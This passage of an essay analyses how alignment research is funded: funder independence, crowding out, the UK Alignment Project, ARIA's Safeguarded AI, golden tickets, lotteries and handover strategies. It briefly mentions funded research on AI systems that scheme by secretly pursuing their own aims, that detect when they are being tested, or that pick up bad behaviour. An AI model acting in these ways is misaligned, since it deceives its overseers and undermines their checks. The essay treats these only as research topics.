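The chance that all k funders refuse is (1 − p)^k. If a group needs new money in two successive rounds, its chance of lasting through both is [1 − (1 − p)^k]^2.

| Funders | Chance that each accepts | Chance of money in one round | Chance of money in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Three | 20% | 48.8% | about 24% |
| Three | 7% | about 20% | about 4% |

With three funders instead of one, the group is about six times as likely to last two rounds. The acceptance rate in the last row is close to the one von Hippel and von Hippel found for applicants without a recent grant. At that rate, three funders give a group only about the same chance as one funder with a 20% acceptance rate.

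Funders that rely on the same reviewers are also less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose that half the time all three funders ask the same expert and follow the advice, effectively making one decision. The chance of getting funded in one round then falls from 48.8% to 34.4%, slightly less than it would be with two independent funders. This problem is likely to be worst in a small subfield, where only a few people can judge the work.

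Wang cites data from a Swiss public funder, where 53 of 239 rejected proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted to score them above the funding line. These proposals might well succeed elsewhere with different reviewers. The other 78% had no such supporter, so another funder with similar reviewers would probably reject most of them too.

Private funders of alignment research are not fully independent of one another. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving donates to an organisation that makes its own grants. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million. The two funds also agreed to share the cost of David Krueger's new alignment laboratory at Cambridge. Sharing the cost was reasonable, but an applicant could not have counted on the two funds as independent chances of getting a grant.

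### Do private donors leave when governments arrive?

Philanthropic donors want to pay for work that would not happen otherwise. If a government starts an alignment programme, a donor may reasonably decide that its money would do more good elsewhere, an effect economists call crowding out. This does little harm if the government pays for the same research the donor supported. But if the government funds interpretability and the donor stops funding alignment altogether, agent foundations research loses the donor's money and gets none from the government.

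Economists have studied crowding out mainly in ordinary charities. Some found that government grants displaced a lot of private income, partly because charities with a grant did less fundraising. Others found little effect, or a small increase in donations. There seems to be no comparable study of alignment.

Private funders do not seem to have left alignment research as a group. Coefficient Giving's spending on the field roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, when governments were already paying for some of the research. Private giving might have grown even faster without government funding, though, and total spending can rise even when a donor leaves a small subfield.

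Individual grantmakers take public money into account. Gleave was often reluctant to pay for doctorates because good applicants could usually get government fellowships or university money, so those who still needed a private grant would tend to be people others had rejected. The fund still gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in Britain, because Elders was ineligible for most of the usual sources after Brexit.

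Gleave's reasoning could harm an unorthodox agenda. Once a public alignment programme exists, a private grantmaker may take a rejection as evidence that the applicant is weak, even if the programme's reviewers did not understand the research. The applicant would then be worse off than if the programme had never existed. A grantmaker can avoid this by checking whether the programme would have funded that kind of work, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with Elders.

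Some private donors keep funding the field, but jointly with the government. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announces a programme shared by two philanthropic organisations, a company and a British public agency. If the partners choose projects together, an applicant gets one decision instead of four. If four funders decided independently and the applicant had a 20% chance with each, the chance of at least one grant would be 59%.

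### Who has paid for agent foundations?

MIRI, which founded the subfield, was funded mainly by private donations. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists it as having the equivalent of ten full-time staff before it gave up technical research in 2024. It stopped because it had come to doubt that technical research could succeed in time, not because a funder cut off its money.

Private donors have also supported individual theorists. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research, including an attempt to define mathematically what it means for a system to pursue a goal. The fund gave John Wentworth $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds will learn similar concepts from the same world. Four of the fund's six managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score. A panel of machine-learning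 researchers who did not share the managers' assumptions might have scored it lower.

The two grants came to about 6% of the $1.65 million the fund awarded in that round. Both were short, and Shimi's was meant to last while Shimi looked for a permanent position, which had been hard to find during the pandemic.

Some public money has reached research of this kind. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims for a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. About three people work on it. Its funders include two public bodies, ARIA and UK AISI, as well as Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. UK AISI also supports a different line of theory, in which researchers try to prove that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power.

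The survey lists no funder for agent foundations itself. Its team spent only about two hours on each entry, so they may have missed some funders, and the survey does not show how much each one gave. But if its list of funders for the learning-theoretic agenda is right, even very abstract theory can get British public money while keeping its private donors.

Agent foundations as a whole shows no sign of depending on governments. So far it has come closer to disappearing under private funding than under public funding. The subfield lost its main employer when MIRI left, and many of the remaining researchers work alone or in small nonprofits. A public grant could help them a good deal, provided private donors did not treat it as a reason to leave.

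### Unfashionable research that public money kept alive

Neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, were out of fashion for long periods before 2012, but Canada supported research on them. Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which receives both government money and private donations. In 2004 CIFAR started a research programme on neural networks under Hinton that included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to neural networks.

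CIFAR backed a small group of people for years without making them persuade a new panel of sceptics every time they wanted to try something. The Canadian case is therefore good evidence that governments can sustain unorthodox research, but weaker evidence about ordinary competitive grants.

In the United States, the Nobel-winning physicist Leon Cooper also worked on neural networks. NIH and NSF both refused to fund the work, according to Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience*. The Office of Naval Research, which judged proposals differently, eventually funded it. All three are public agencies, so a country can offer researchers several chances without private donors if its agencies use different methods to judge proposals.

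Lab-grown meat came closer to failure because it depended heavily on the Dutch government. The government was a major funder and kept the research going for many years, then cut its support shortly before 2010. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who studied how ten technology fields grew, think the field could have faded away at that point. Instead, about 30 laboratories were working on it by 2012, and in 2013 Mark Post presented a lab-grown hamburger at a televised tasting. Snodin and Kinniment judge that by then the field no longer relied on any small group of funders.

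### Was the idea any good?

Famous rejections are a poor guide to how many good ideas disappear. Scientific American's *Why Are Scientists So Fascinated by Rejection?* points out that people usually tell the story of a rejection only when the researcher later succeeded. For example, Craig Venter applied to NIH for funding to sequence a bacterium's genome by a new method, but started without waiting for an answer. Good Science Project reports that the genome was nearly complete when NIH rejected the proposal on the grounds that the method would not work. If Venter had waited for the grant and then given up, there would be no story. People also don't tell stories about the many bad ideas that reviewers were right to reject.

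Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest a better test, comparing the risky and safe grants that did win renewal. If panels held both to the same standard, both should do about equally well afterwards. Later patents cited publications from the risky grants more often, which suggests that panels had held those grants to a higher standard. On one of the four measures, the result reversed after they controlled for earlier productivity. In the revised abstract, they also report a larger penalty for new investigators, whose potential is hardest to judge. This is reasonably good evidence that panels stop some medical research they should continue. But the test works only on large groups of grants, and patents would be a very strange measure of success for agent foundations.

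For a single agenda, it is more useful to ask why people stopped working on it. If someone found a counterexample, the main predictions failed, or another approach solved the same problem, the research probably ended for a good reason. If the money ran out while capable people still wanted to continue, we have learned little about the idea.

Some ideas are much easier to settle than others. Marshall and Warren's claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion, but they could test it fairly directly, and Marshall swallowed the bacteria to do so. Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours acquire a blood supply was harder to build on, and for more than a decade few scientists engaged with it. Agent foundations is more like Folkman's case, although Folkman could at least do experiments.

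Drexler's atomically precise manufacturing and a programme to reverse ageing were the only two of the ten fields Snodin and Kinniment studied that never became self-sustaining. Unlike most of the others, both faced opposition from mainstream scientists and had no early prototypes. A bad idea would have these problems, but so might a good idea that nobody had paid to develop. Snodin and Kinniment also chose the fields partly from what they already knew, so two failures are not enough to show whether the ideas were bad or lacked funding.

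Funders could make it easier to tell a lack of money from a lack of merit by recording why they rejected a proposal. LSE's *Fundable but not funded* (2016) suggests labelling unlucky applications "unsuccessful at this time" to avoid this confusion. This would help proposals near the funding line more than those that every reviewer disliked.

Supporters of an agenda can also help by stating in advance what would persuade them to stop. For agent foundations, they might agree to give up if ten years of steady funding produced no theorem that helped anyone predict how a real AI system behaves. If the money ran out after two years, everyone would know that the idea had not been fully tested.

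## Funding arrangements that reduce the risks, and the cost of waiting

An unorthodox agenda needs funding to get a fair test. Governments and donors have tried several funding arrangements that might avoid the harms described so far. The table lists the arrangements most likely to reduce each risk.

| Risk | Arrangement that might help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious review panels | A lottery among proposals near the funding line, or a programme manager who can overrule the panel | A lottery does nothing for a proposal that every reviewer marks down |
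| Drift towards near-term safety | A call that welcomes theory and does not demand a working system | Reviewers may still want practical results |
| Dilution | Alignment specialists who draw up the shortlist and advise newcomers | The specialists' own tastes decide what gets through |
| Delay | Short first applications, rolling calls, and private money to cover gaps | A quick first reading gives unfamiliar ideas little time |
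| Political control | Money from several countries and from private donors | The partners may all rely on one agency to run the programme |
| Loss of unorthodox work | Long grants, and a private reserve for work that public funders reject | Some donors have to stay after the government arrives |

### How the UK Alignment Project chooses

The Alignment Project uses more of these arrangements than NSF's programme did. The UK AI Security Institute runs the £27 million fund. The 16 backers it names include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services), philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and venture investors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

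The Alignment Project offers universities and nonprofits grants of £50,000 to £1 million. A company may instead get venture investment in return for part ownership, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Unlike NSF in 2023, the fund also accepts independent researchers, and it may pair them with an organisation that can manage the grant.

Applicants begin with a short form. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. Alignment researchers at the institute, called Research Sponsors, review the forms against five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then works with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve the plan. A separate panel assesses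 the full proposals, and a selection board makes the decisions. Sponsors do not sit on the panel, so they do not assess proposals they helped to write.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, from a short form. It then funded 60, which is 59% of the shortlist and about 7.5% of all applications.

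This saves applicants a lot of work. If the 700 or so people who lost at the first stage had each spent 116 hours on a full proposal, the average that American astronomers and psychologists reported, together they would have wasted about 45 years of full-time work. But it also means the institute's staff made most of the rejections, based on about 1,200 words each. They know alignment far better than a typical research council's reviewers, so they are less likely to misunderstand an unusual proposal. But if they dislike an agenda, the independent panel will never see it.

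Proposals have to pass all five criteria, which may disadvantage theoretical work more than averaging the scores would. Suppose a theorist has a 90% chance of passing each of the other four criteria but only a 40% chance on actionability, which requires "clear, tangible outputs" and some thought about what industry or regulators need. The chance of passing all five is about 26%, compared with 66% without the actionability test. AISI says it has no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits, but a criterion can still favour one kind of work.

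The sponsors are probably the fund's best protection against dilution. An economist who has never worked on AI can spend several weeks with a sponsor who knows which parts of the problem matter, and often speaks with them monthly after winning funding. NSF's applicants had only the text of the call for proposals and a few months to respond. A sponsor might steer an unusual idea towards the institute's interests, but applicants who already know the field can more easily resist that.

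The fund serves small organisations and rejected applicants less well. It normally pays monthly in arrears, so a nonprofit with ten people on a grant, each costing $10,000 a month, would need $100,000 of its own before the first payment. Unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback, so they can't tell whether reviewers doubted their whole approach or just found the plan weak.

### How much theory and unorthodox work got through?

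The call was unusually open to theory. MyResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the call's priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic theory and game theory, with interpretability eighth. AISI wrote on LessWrong that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". Agent foundations has no heading of its own among the theoretical subjects, but in *Our priority research areas* AISI invites projects outside the list if they address the same goals.

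Announcements by the institute and by the winners' employers describe eight of the 60 projects, and at least three of the eight are mainly theory. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is how a designer could influence an AI system by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which people cannot choose for one another. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University are studying misalignment and trust between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Ben Van Roy of Stanford aims to model mathematically how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy's project would have had difficulty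 meeting NSF's 2023 requirements because it has no particular system to test.

The others are more practical or mix theory with experiments. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany will pay five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when someone is testing them. Linglong Kong will test a statistical method for correcting a model that picks up bad behaviour during use. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, says the grant is worth $165,000 for a year, with an option for another year. Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. John Duchi, also at Stanford, leads a project on what data an AI system needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

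The eighth project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Bengio is also one of the advisers who guide the fund's direction. AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but in a field this small it is hard to find advisers with no connection to any applicant.

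These eight projects are a small sample. They are also not a random one, because the institute picked three to illustrate the fund's range and universities like to publicise their successes. Still, the fund clearly accepts theory, and nothing in NSF's first round resembled Van Roy's project. It is less clear how well unorthodox work did. Most of these winners are established academics applying respected methods to a new problem. None of the eight covers the central questions of agent foundations, although UK AISI has also funded the learning-theoretic agenda, which is just as abstract.

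### What happened to the second round

In February 2026, the UK government announced that a second round would open that summer, but it did not. The fund's website now says applications are closed and the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

This matters because the grants are short. AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects and only four to six months for those it paid for directly. Some of the shortest may already have ended, with no second round to apply to. A university professor can wait for the next scheme, but a small group that had hired people because of the government's announcement would be in trouble. Having many backers does not solve this problem. They share the cost, but one institute runs the competition, so applicants could not simply turn to the other 15 when the next round failed to open. A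 subfield would need some funders that run their own competitions.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA gives individual programme directors much more power. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with an ambitious plan. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme's revised thesis, describes that plan and then explains what changed.

The original idea was to put powerful AI systems behind a "gatekeeper". Experts would build a mathematical model of a power grid, for example, and specify what counts as safe, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid and supply a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the proposal meets the specification. Certificates can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a small trusted program could check one even if nobody trusted the AI system. The programme's founders hoped to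 persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a nonprofit to develop the machine-learning part. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then cancelled the competition close to the deadline. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) interviews David Dalrymple, the director at the time, who had come to expect ordinary AI development to soon provide many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. One of them suggested stopping the competition immediately. Dalrymple agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive soon afterwards.

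ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for proving that other software and systems are correct. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also announced that it would drop a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy and concentrate on cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director. Ammann says another reason for the new direction was that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

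ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses on practical security. According to the latest version of the programme's page, ARIA is inviting teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and another group attacks what they build. ARIA accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter, but may fund none in a given quarter. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

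Dalrymple used his discretion to withhold the £18 million, a kind of decision that most public funders handle badly. An agency bound by its published call would probably have awarded the money even after its director had stopped believing in the project. It might also have taken years to fund the mathematical theory behind the programme. ARIA is still funding that theory, which uses category theory to describe very different systems in one language.

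The same freedom makes the programme hard to depend on. Teams that had spent months preparing for the £18 million competition lost the opportunity after a few conversations, for reasons unrelated to their proposals. The programme has also moved towards near-term safety, since secure software is useful whether or not anyone solves alignment. Dalrymple may well have been right on both counts, but a group that relied on him would still have needed another funder.

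### Do golden tickets find neglected work?

A funder that wants to keep its panels could let individual reviewers overrule them. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a "golden ticket" that guarantees funding for a single proposal. NSF set up an Office of Metascience in September 2026 and has proposed trials of golden tickets in its latest budget request. The tickets seem well suited to unorthodox research, because one convinced reviewer is enough to get a proposal funded.

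Wang's test on 10,625 rejected conference papers is the most direct evidence on whether a lone supporter knows something the panel missed. Wang measured lone support by the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Wang then used each selection rule to choose extra papers, equal in number to 10% of those the conference had accepted that year. The table compares the later citations of these papers with those of papers chosen by lottery from all the rejected ones.

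| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Wang also compared pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one of the two had a reviewer score high enough for acceptance. Among the 698 pairs with citation records, that paper's advantage was 0.17 points, which is practically nothing.

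This is a serious problem for the simplest argument for golden tickets, but real tickets might work better. A reviewer who has only one will probably save it for a proposal they feel strongly about, and may know things that a score cannot express. The test also provides little evidence about proposals with several supporters. The contested alignment proposal that scored 9, 9, 4, 8 and 4 has no gap between its two highest scores, so Wang's rule would rank it low. With a real ticket, either of the reviewers who gave it a 9 could still get it funded. Villum could compare the outcomes of its ticket-funded projects with those of similar proposals. So far, the published study of its programme covers only how grantees perceive risk.

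### Why citations are a poor test of unorthodox work

Golden tickets are meant to find rare successes, which barely change an average citation percentile. Suppose a funder uses 100 tickets, and 99 of the projects are ordinary while one starts a new field. If that one paper ranks at the 99.9th percentile instead of the 50th, the average for all 100 rises by only half a point. Wang's intervals are several points wide, so the test could easily miss a success that would justify the scheme.

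The short citation window also puts novel papers at a disadvantage, since they tend to gain readers slowly. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Some of these may never have appeared anywhere, but the data may have missed what happened to others.

Citations also depend on how many people work on a subject. A brilliant paper cited by all 20 people who study agent foundations may still have fewer citations than a routine paper about language models. Wentworth would object that citations reflect what the typical researcher finds useful, since he thinks the typical researcher's judgement is the problem. Some alignment theory first appears on forums such as LessWrong, where citation databases may miss it.

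A funder could ask instead whether later researchers used a result, or whether it changed how a developer trains or tests models or ruled out an approach that others were pursuing. Answering these questions requires expert judgement, and experts may disagree. But the questions are closer to what the funder wants to know, and a theorist could agree to them before the grant starts.

### Where a lottery would help

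Some funders use chance more openly. In one scheme, New Zealand's Health Research Council filters proposals by peer review and then awards grants by ballot. Wang cites a survey in which applicants to the scheme favoured this approach by about two to one, and another in which scientists generally rejected pure lotteries but accepted them if proposals were filtered first.

The case for a partial lottery is that reviewers can spot serious flaws but are poor at ranking sound proposals. The Australian medical council, for example, could have funded the 9% of proposals that won in every simulation, then drawn lots for the remaining grants among the 29% that won in only some. Each proposal in the draw would have had about a 48% chance of funding. The contested alignment proposal would probably be in such a draw, since its average score was just below the funding line, but a proposal with scores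 of 6, 6, 5, 6 and 6 might not be.

Which proposals the funder admits to the lottery therefore matters more than the draw. Wang's results suggest that a lottery among all rejected proposals would discard useful information, because the highest-scoring ones did better than a random selection. A lottery limited to proposals that score close to the funding line loses much less information, but gives no chance to an agenda that every reviewer misunderstands.

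Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, propose a different filter, in which a researcher would first submit a study plan to a journal. If reviewers found the method sound, the journal would promise to publish the results whatever they were, and a funder could then support the study directly or enter it in a lottery. Reviewers might be more open to unusual ideas if they judged only the method and did not have to worry about wasting the funder's money.

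This could work for experiments on deception, where a team can specify its tests in advance. It suits fast-moving work less well, because researchers must follow the approved plan even if a better model comes out the next month. It would not help much with agent foundations, where researchers often cannot describe their method until they have found the right definition.

### Managers with discretion and grants that tolerate failure

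There is some evidence that programme managers choose differently from panels. At the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an American agency for energy technology, directors read expert reviews but make their own choices. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), whose study Wang summarises, found that the directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

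That is encouraging for the contested proposal, because a manager could fund it without relying on the luck of getting a favorable review panel. But a manager at ARPA-E can often tell whether a battery stores more energy than the last one, while an alignment manager with no trustworthy measure of progress could fund a bad idea for years. Discretion probably works best in alignment if the manager understands the subject, has a fixed term, and is not the only source of money.

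Longer grants may matter even more than better selection. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds people instead of projects, gives them years to work, and tolerates early failures. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase exceptional work.

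The institute picks outstanding researchers rather than assigning grants at random, and its judges may have seen promise in them that their earlier papers did not show. The institute also gives them more freedom, more prestige and often more money, so the length of the grant may not be what mattered most. Still, the study fits the evidence that NIH panels penalise researchers who take risks between one grant and the next.

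Longer grants also help a group survive bad luck. Suppose a group needs eight years to develop an idea and has a 60% chance of winning each renewal. With two-year grants, it needs three renewals and has about a 22% chance of lasting the full eight years. With four-year grants, it needs only one renewal, so its chance is 60%. The longest projects that the Alignment Project recommends last two years, and AI Forge's awards last one year.

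Governments have good reasons to prefer short grants. Officials have to explain failures to the public, and a long commitment ties up money that a later government may want to spend differently. In a field that changes as quickly as alignment, a long grant also has to let researchers change their plans. CIFAR managed this when it funded neural network research, but most research councils would find it difficult.

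### What does waiting cost?

Since each arrangement has weaknesses, cautious researchers might refuse public money until their subfield has better methods and more reviewers, but some research would then never happen. The Alignment Project opened with £15 million, or about $20 million, compared with the $12 million that Transformer counted in Open Philanthropy's technical alignment and oversight funding for the year before. Coefficient Giving has since expanded a great deal, but that may not help theorists whose work it doesn't favour.

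Waiting can also prevent the field from becoming ready. A subfield gets qualified reviewers by employing people, and theorists usually need salaries for years before anyone can tell whether their methods work. Sixty projects will probably train quite a few people who can judge the next round. However, a subfield can mature without relying mainly on public money, as interpretability did when it grew from dozens of papers a year to hundreds.

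The risk of waiting also depends on how fast AI advances. When the Alignment Project launched, Geoffrey Irving warned that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". At METR's latest rate, AI's time horizon would double nearly seven times during a two-year wait. If very capable systems arrive within a few years, research that starts after the field has settled its standards may come too late to influence those systems. A delay of a couple of years would matter much less if they take decades.

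Private funding also has risks. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for more than 60% of the 2025 total for the 13 private funders in Manifund's digest, and will probably account for over half in 2026. If it changed its mind, that would affect more of the field than losing any one government programme. Few people are in a position to criticise it. Even Transformer, which analysed Open Philanthropy's grants, disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. Several other large donors also made their money in technology, so a fall in technology shares could hurt them at the same time.

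The collapse of FTX shows how suddenly a donor can run out of money. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed the Future Fund, a large new donor to AI safety and other causes. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Some recipients also had to worry that FTX's creditors would want back money they had already received. A group that loses a public grant can at least ask a court to restore it, as researchers at the University of California did, but suing a donor with no money is unlikely to help.

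### Companies as funders

If governments delay funding, AI companies may provide some of the missing money. They know the technology and can offer access to models that no university could build. But they have an interest in which risks researchers study and how serious those risks look.

The grants so far differ in how closely they follow a company's interests. The jointly financed AI Safety Fund gave its latest grantees more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Its calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, which are mostly near-term subjects. But one grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service, to support safety research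 on open-weight models, which anyone can download. These credits may pay for an experiment but not a researcher's salary.

OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project looks safer because a public institute runs the selection. OpenAI has said its money will not influence which projects win, according to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. But the fund's original guidance lets each backer score applications by its own criteria, so the protection depends partly on OpenAI not doing so. There is no evidence that OpenAI has interfered. Still, a researcher who hopes for more money may avoid a study that would embarrass a backer, and nobody outside would notice.

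Company money may therefore be most useful for computing and model access, while other funders pay the salaries. If a company withdrew its credits after an unwelcome result, the researchers would lose an experiment but keep their jobs.

### Full, partial or delayed handover

A subfield can take government money without depending on it. In a hypothetical example, a government offers to fund 20 research posts for two years, with a 60% chance of renewing them for two more. Private donors can afford ten posts for all four years. They could keep the government out, leave when it arrives, or stay and pay for five posts.

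| | Delayed handover | Full handover | Partial handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private posts | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Public posts at the start | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected years of research work over four years | 40 | 64 | 84 |
| Posts left if the government does not renew | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Full handover produces more work than delay, even with a 40% chance that everyone loses their job halfway through. But if cautious reviewers and near-term priorities reduce the value of a public post by more than 37.5%, delay produces more useful work. Partial handover produces more useful work than delay unless public posts lose over two-thirds of their value, and it frees half of the donors' money for something else.

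The example leaves out Wentworth's worry that newcomers could damage the whole field, including the private posts. It also assumes that donors will stay. Each donor has a reason to leave once the government is paying, so a partial handover needs at least one of them to promise in advance to stay.

One way to reduce the risks is a philanthropic reserve, which is private money set aside for good work that public funders reject. The easiest candidates to find are the 41 teams that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund. Funding all of them at the average award of £450,000 would cost about £18 million. But they had already impressed the institute's staff, so other funders may well support them. An unorthodox agenda is more likely to be among the 700 or so applications that failed at the first stage.

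A reserve for those could be much smaller. One per cent of Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 spending on AI safety is about $10 million, enough to give 100 theorists $100,000 each for a year. That is probably more people than work full-time on agent foundations. The money would do more good if it paid 25 of them for four years, because they could finish something before they had to apply for funding again.

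The reserve would need its own reviewers, because the public programme's experts would mostly reject the same work again. It could not rely on the programme's reasons for rejecting an application either, since the Alignment Project gives rejected applicants no individual feedback. Some of the rejected work will be bad, and the reserve should turn most of it down. Its reviewers could ask whether the applicant understands the main objections and has said what result would change their mind.

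A reserve could also lend money to groups that are waiting for late public grants or have to pay salaries before the government reimburses them. These loans would cost donors little, because the groups would repay most of the money.
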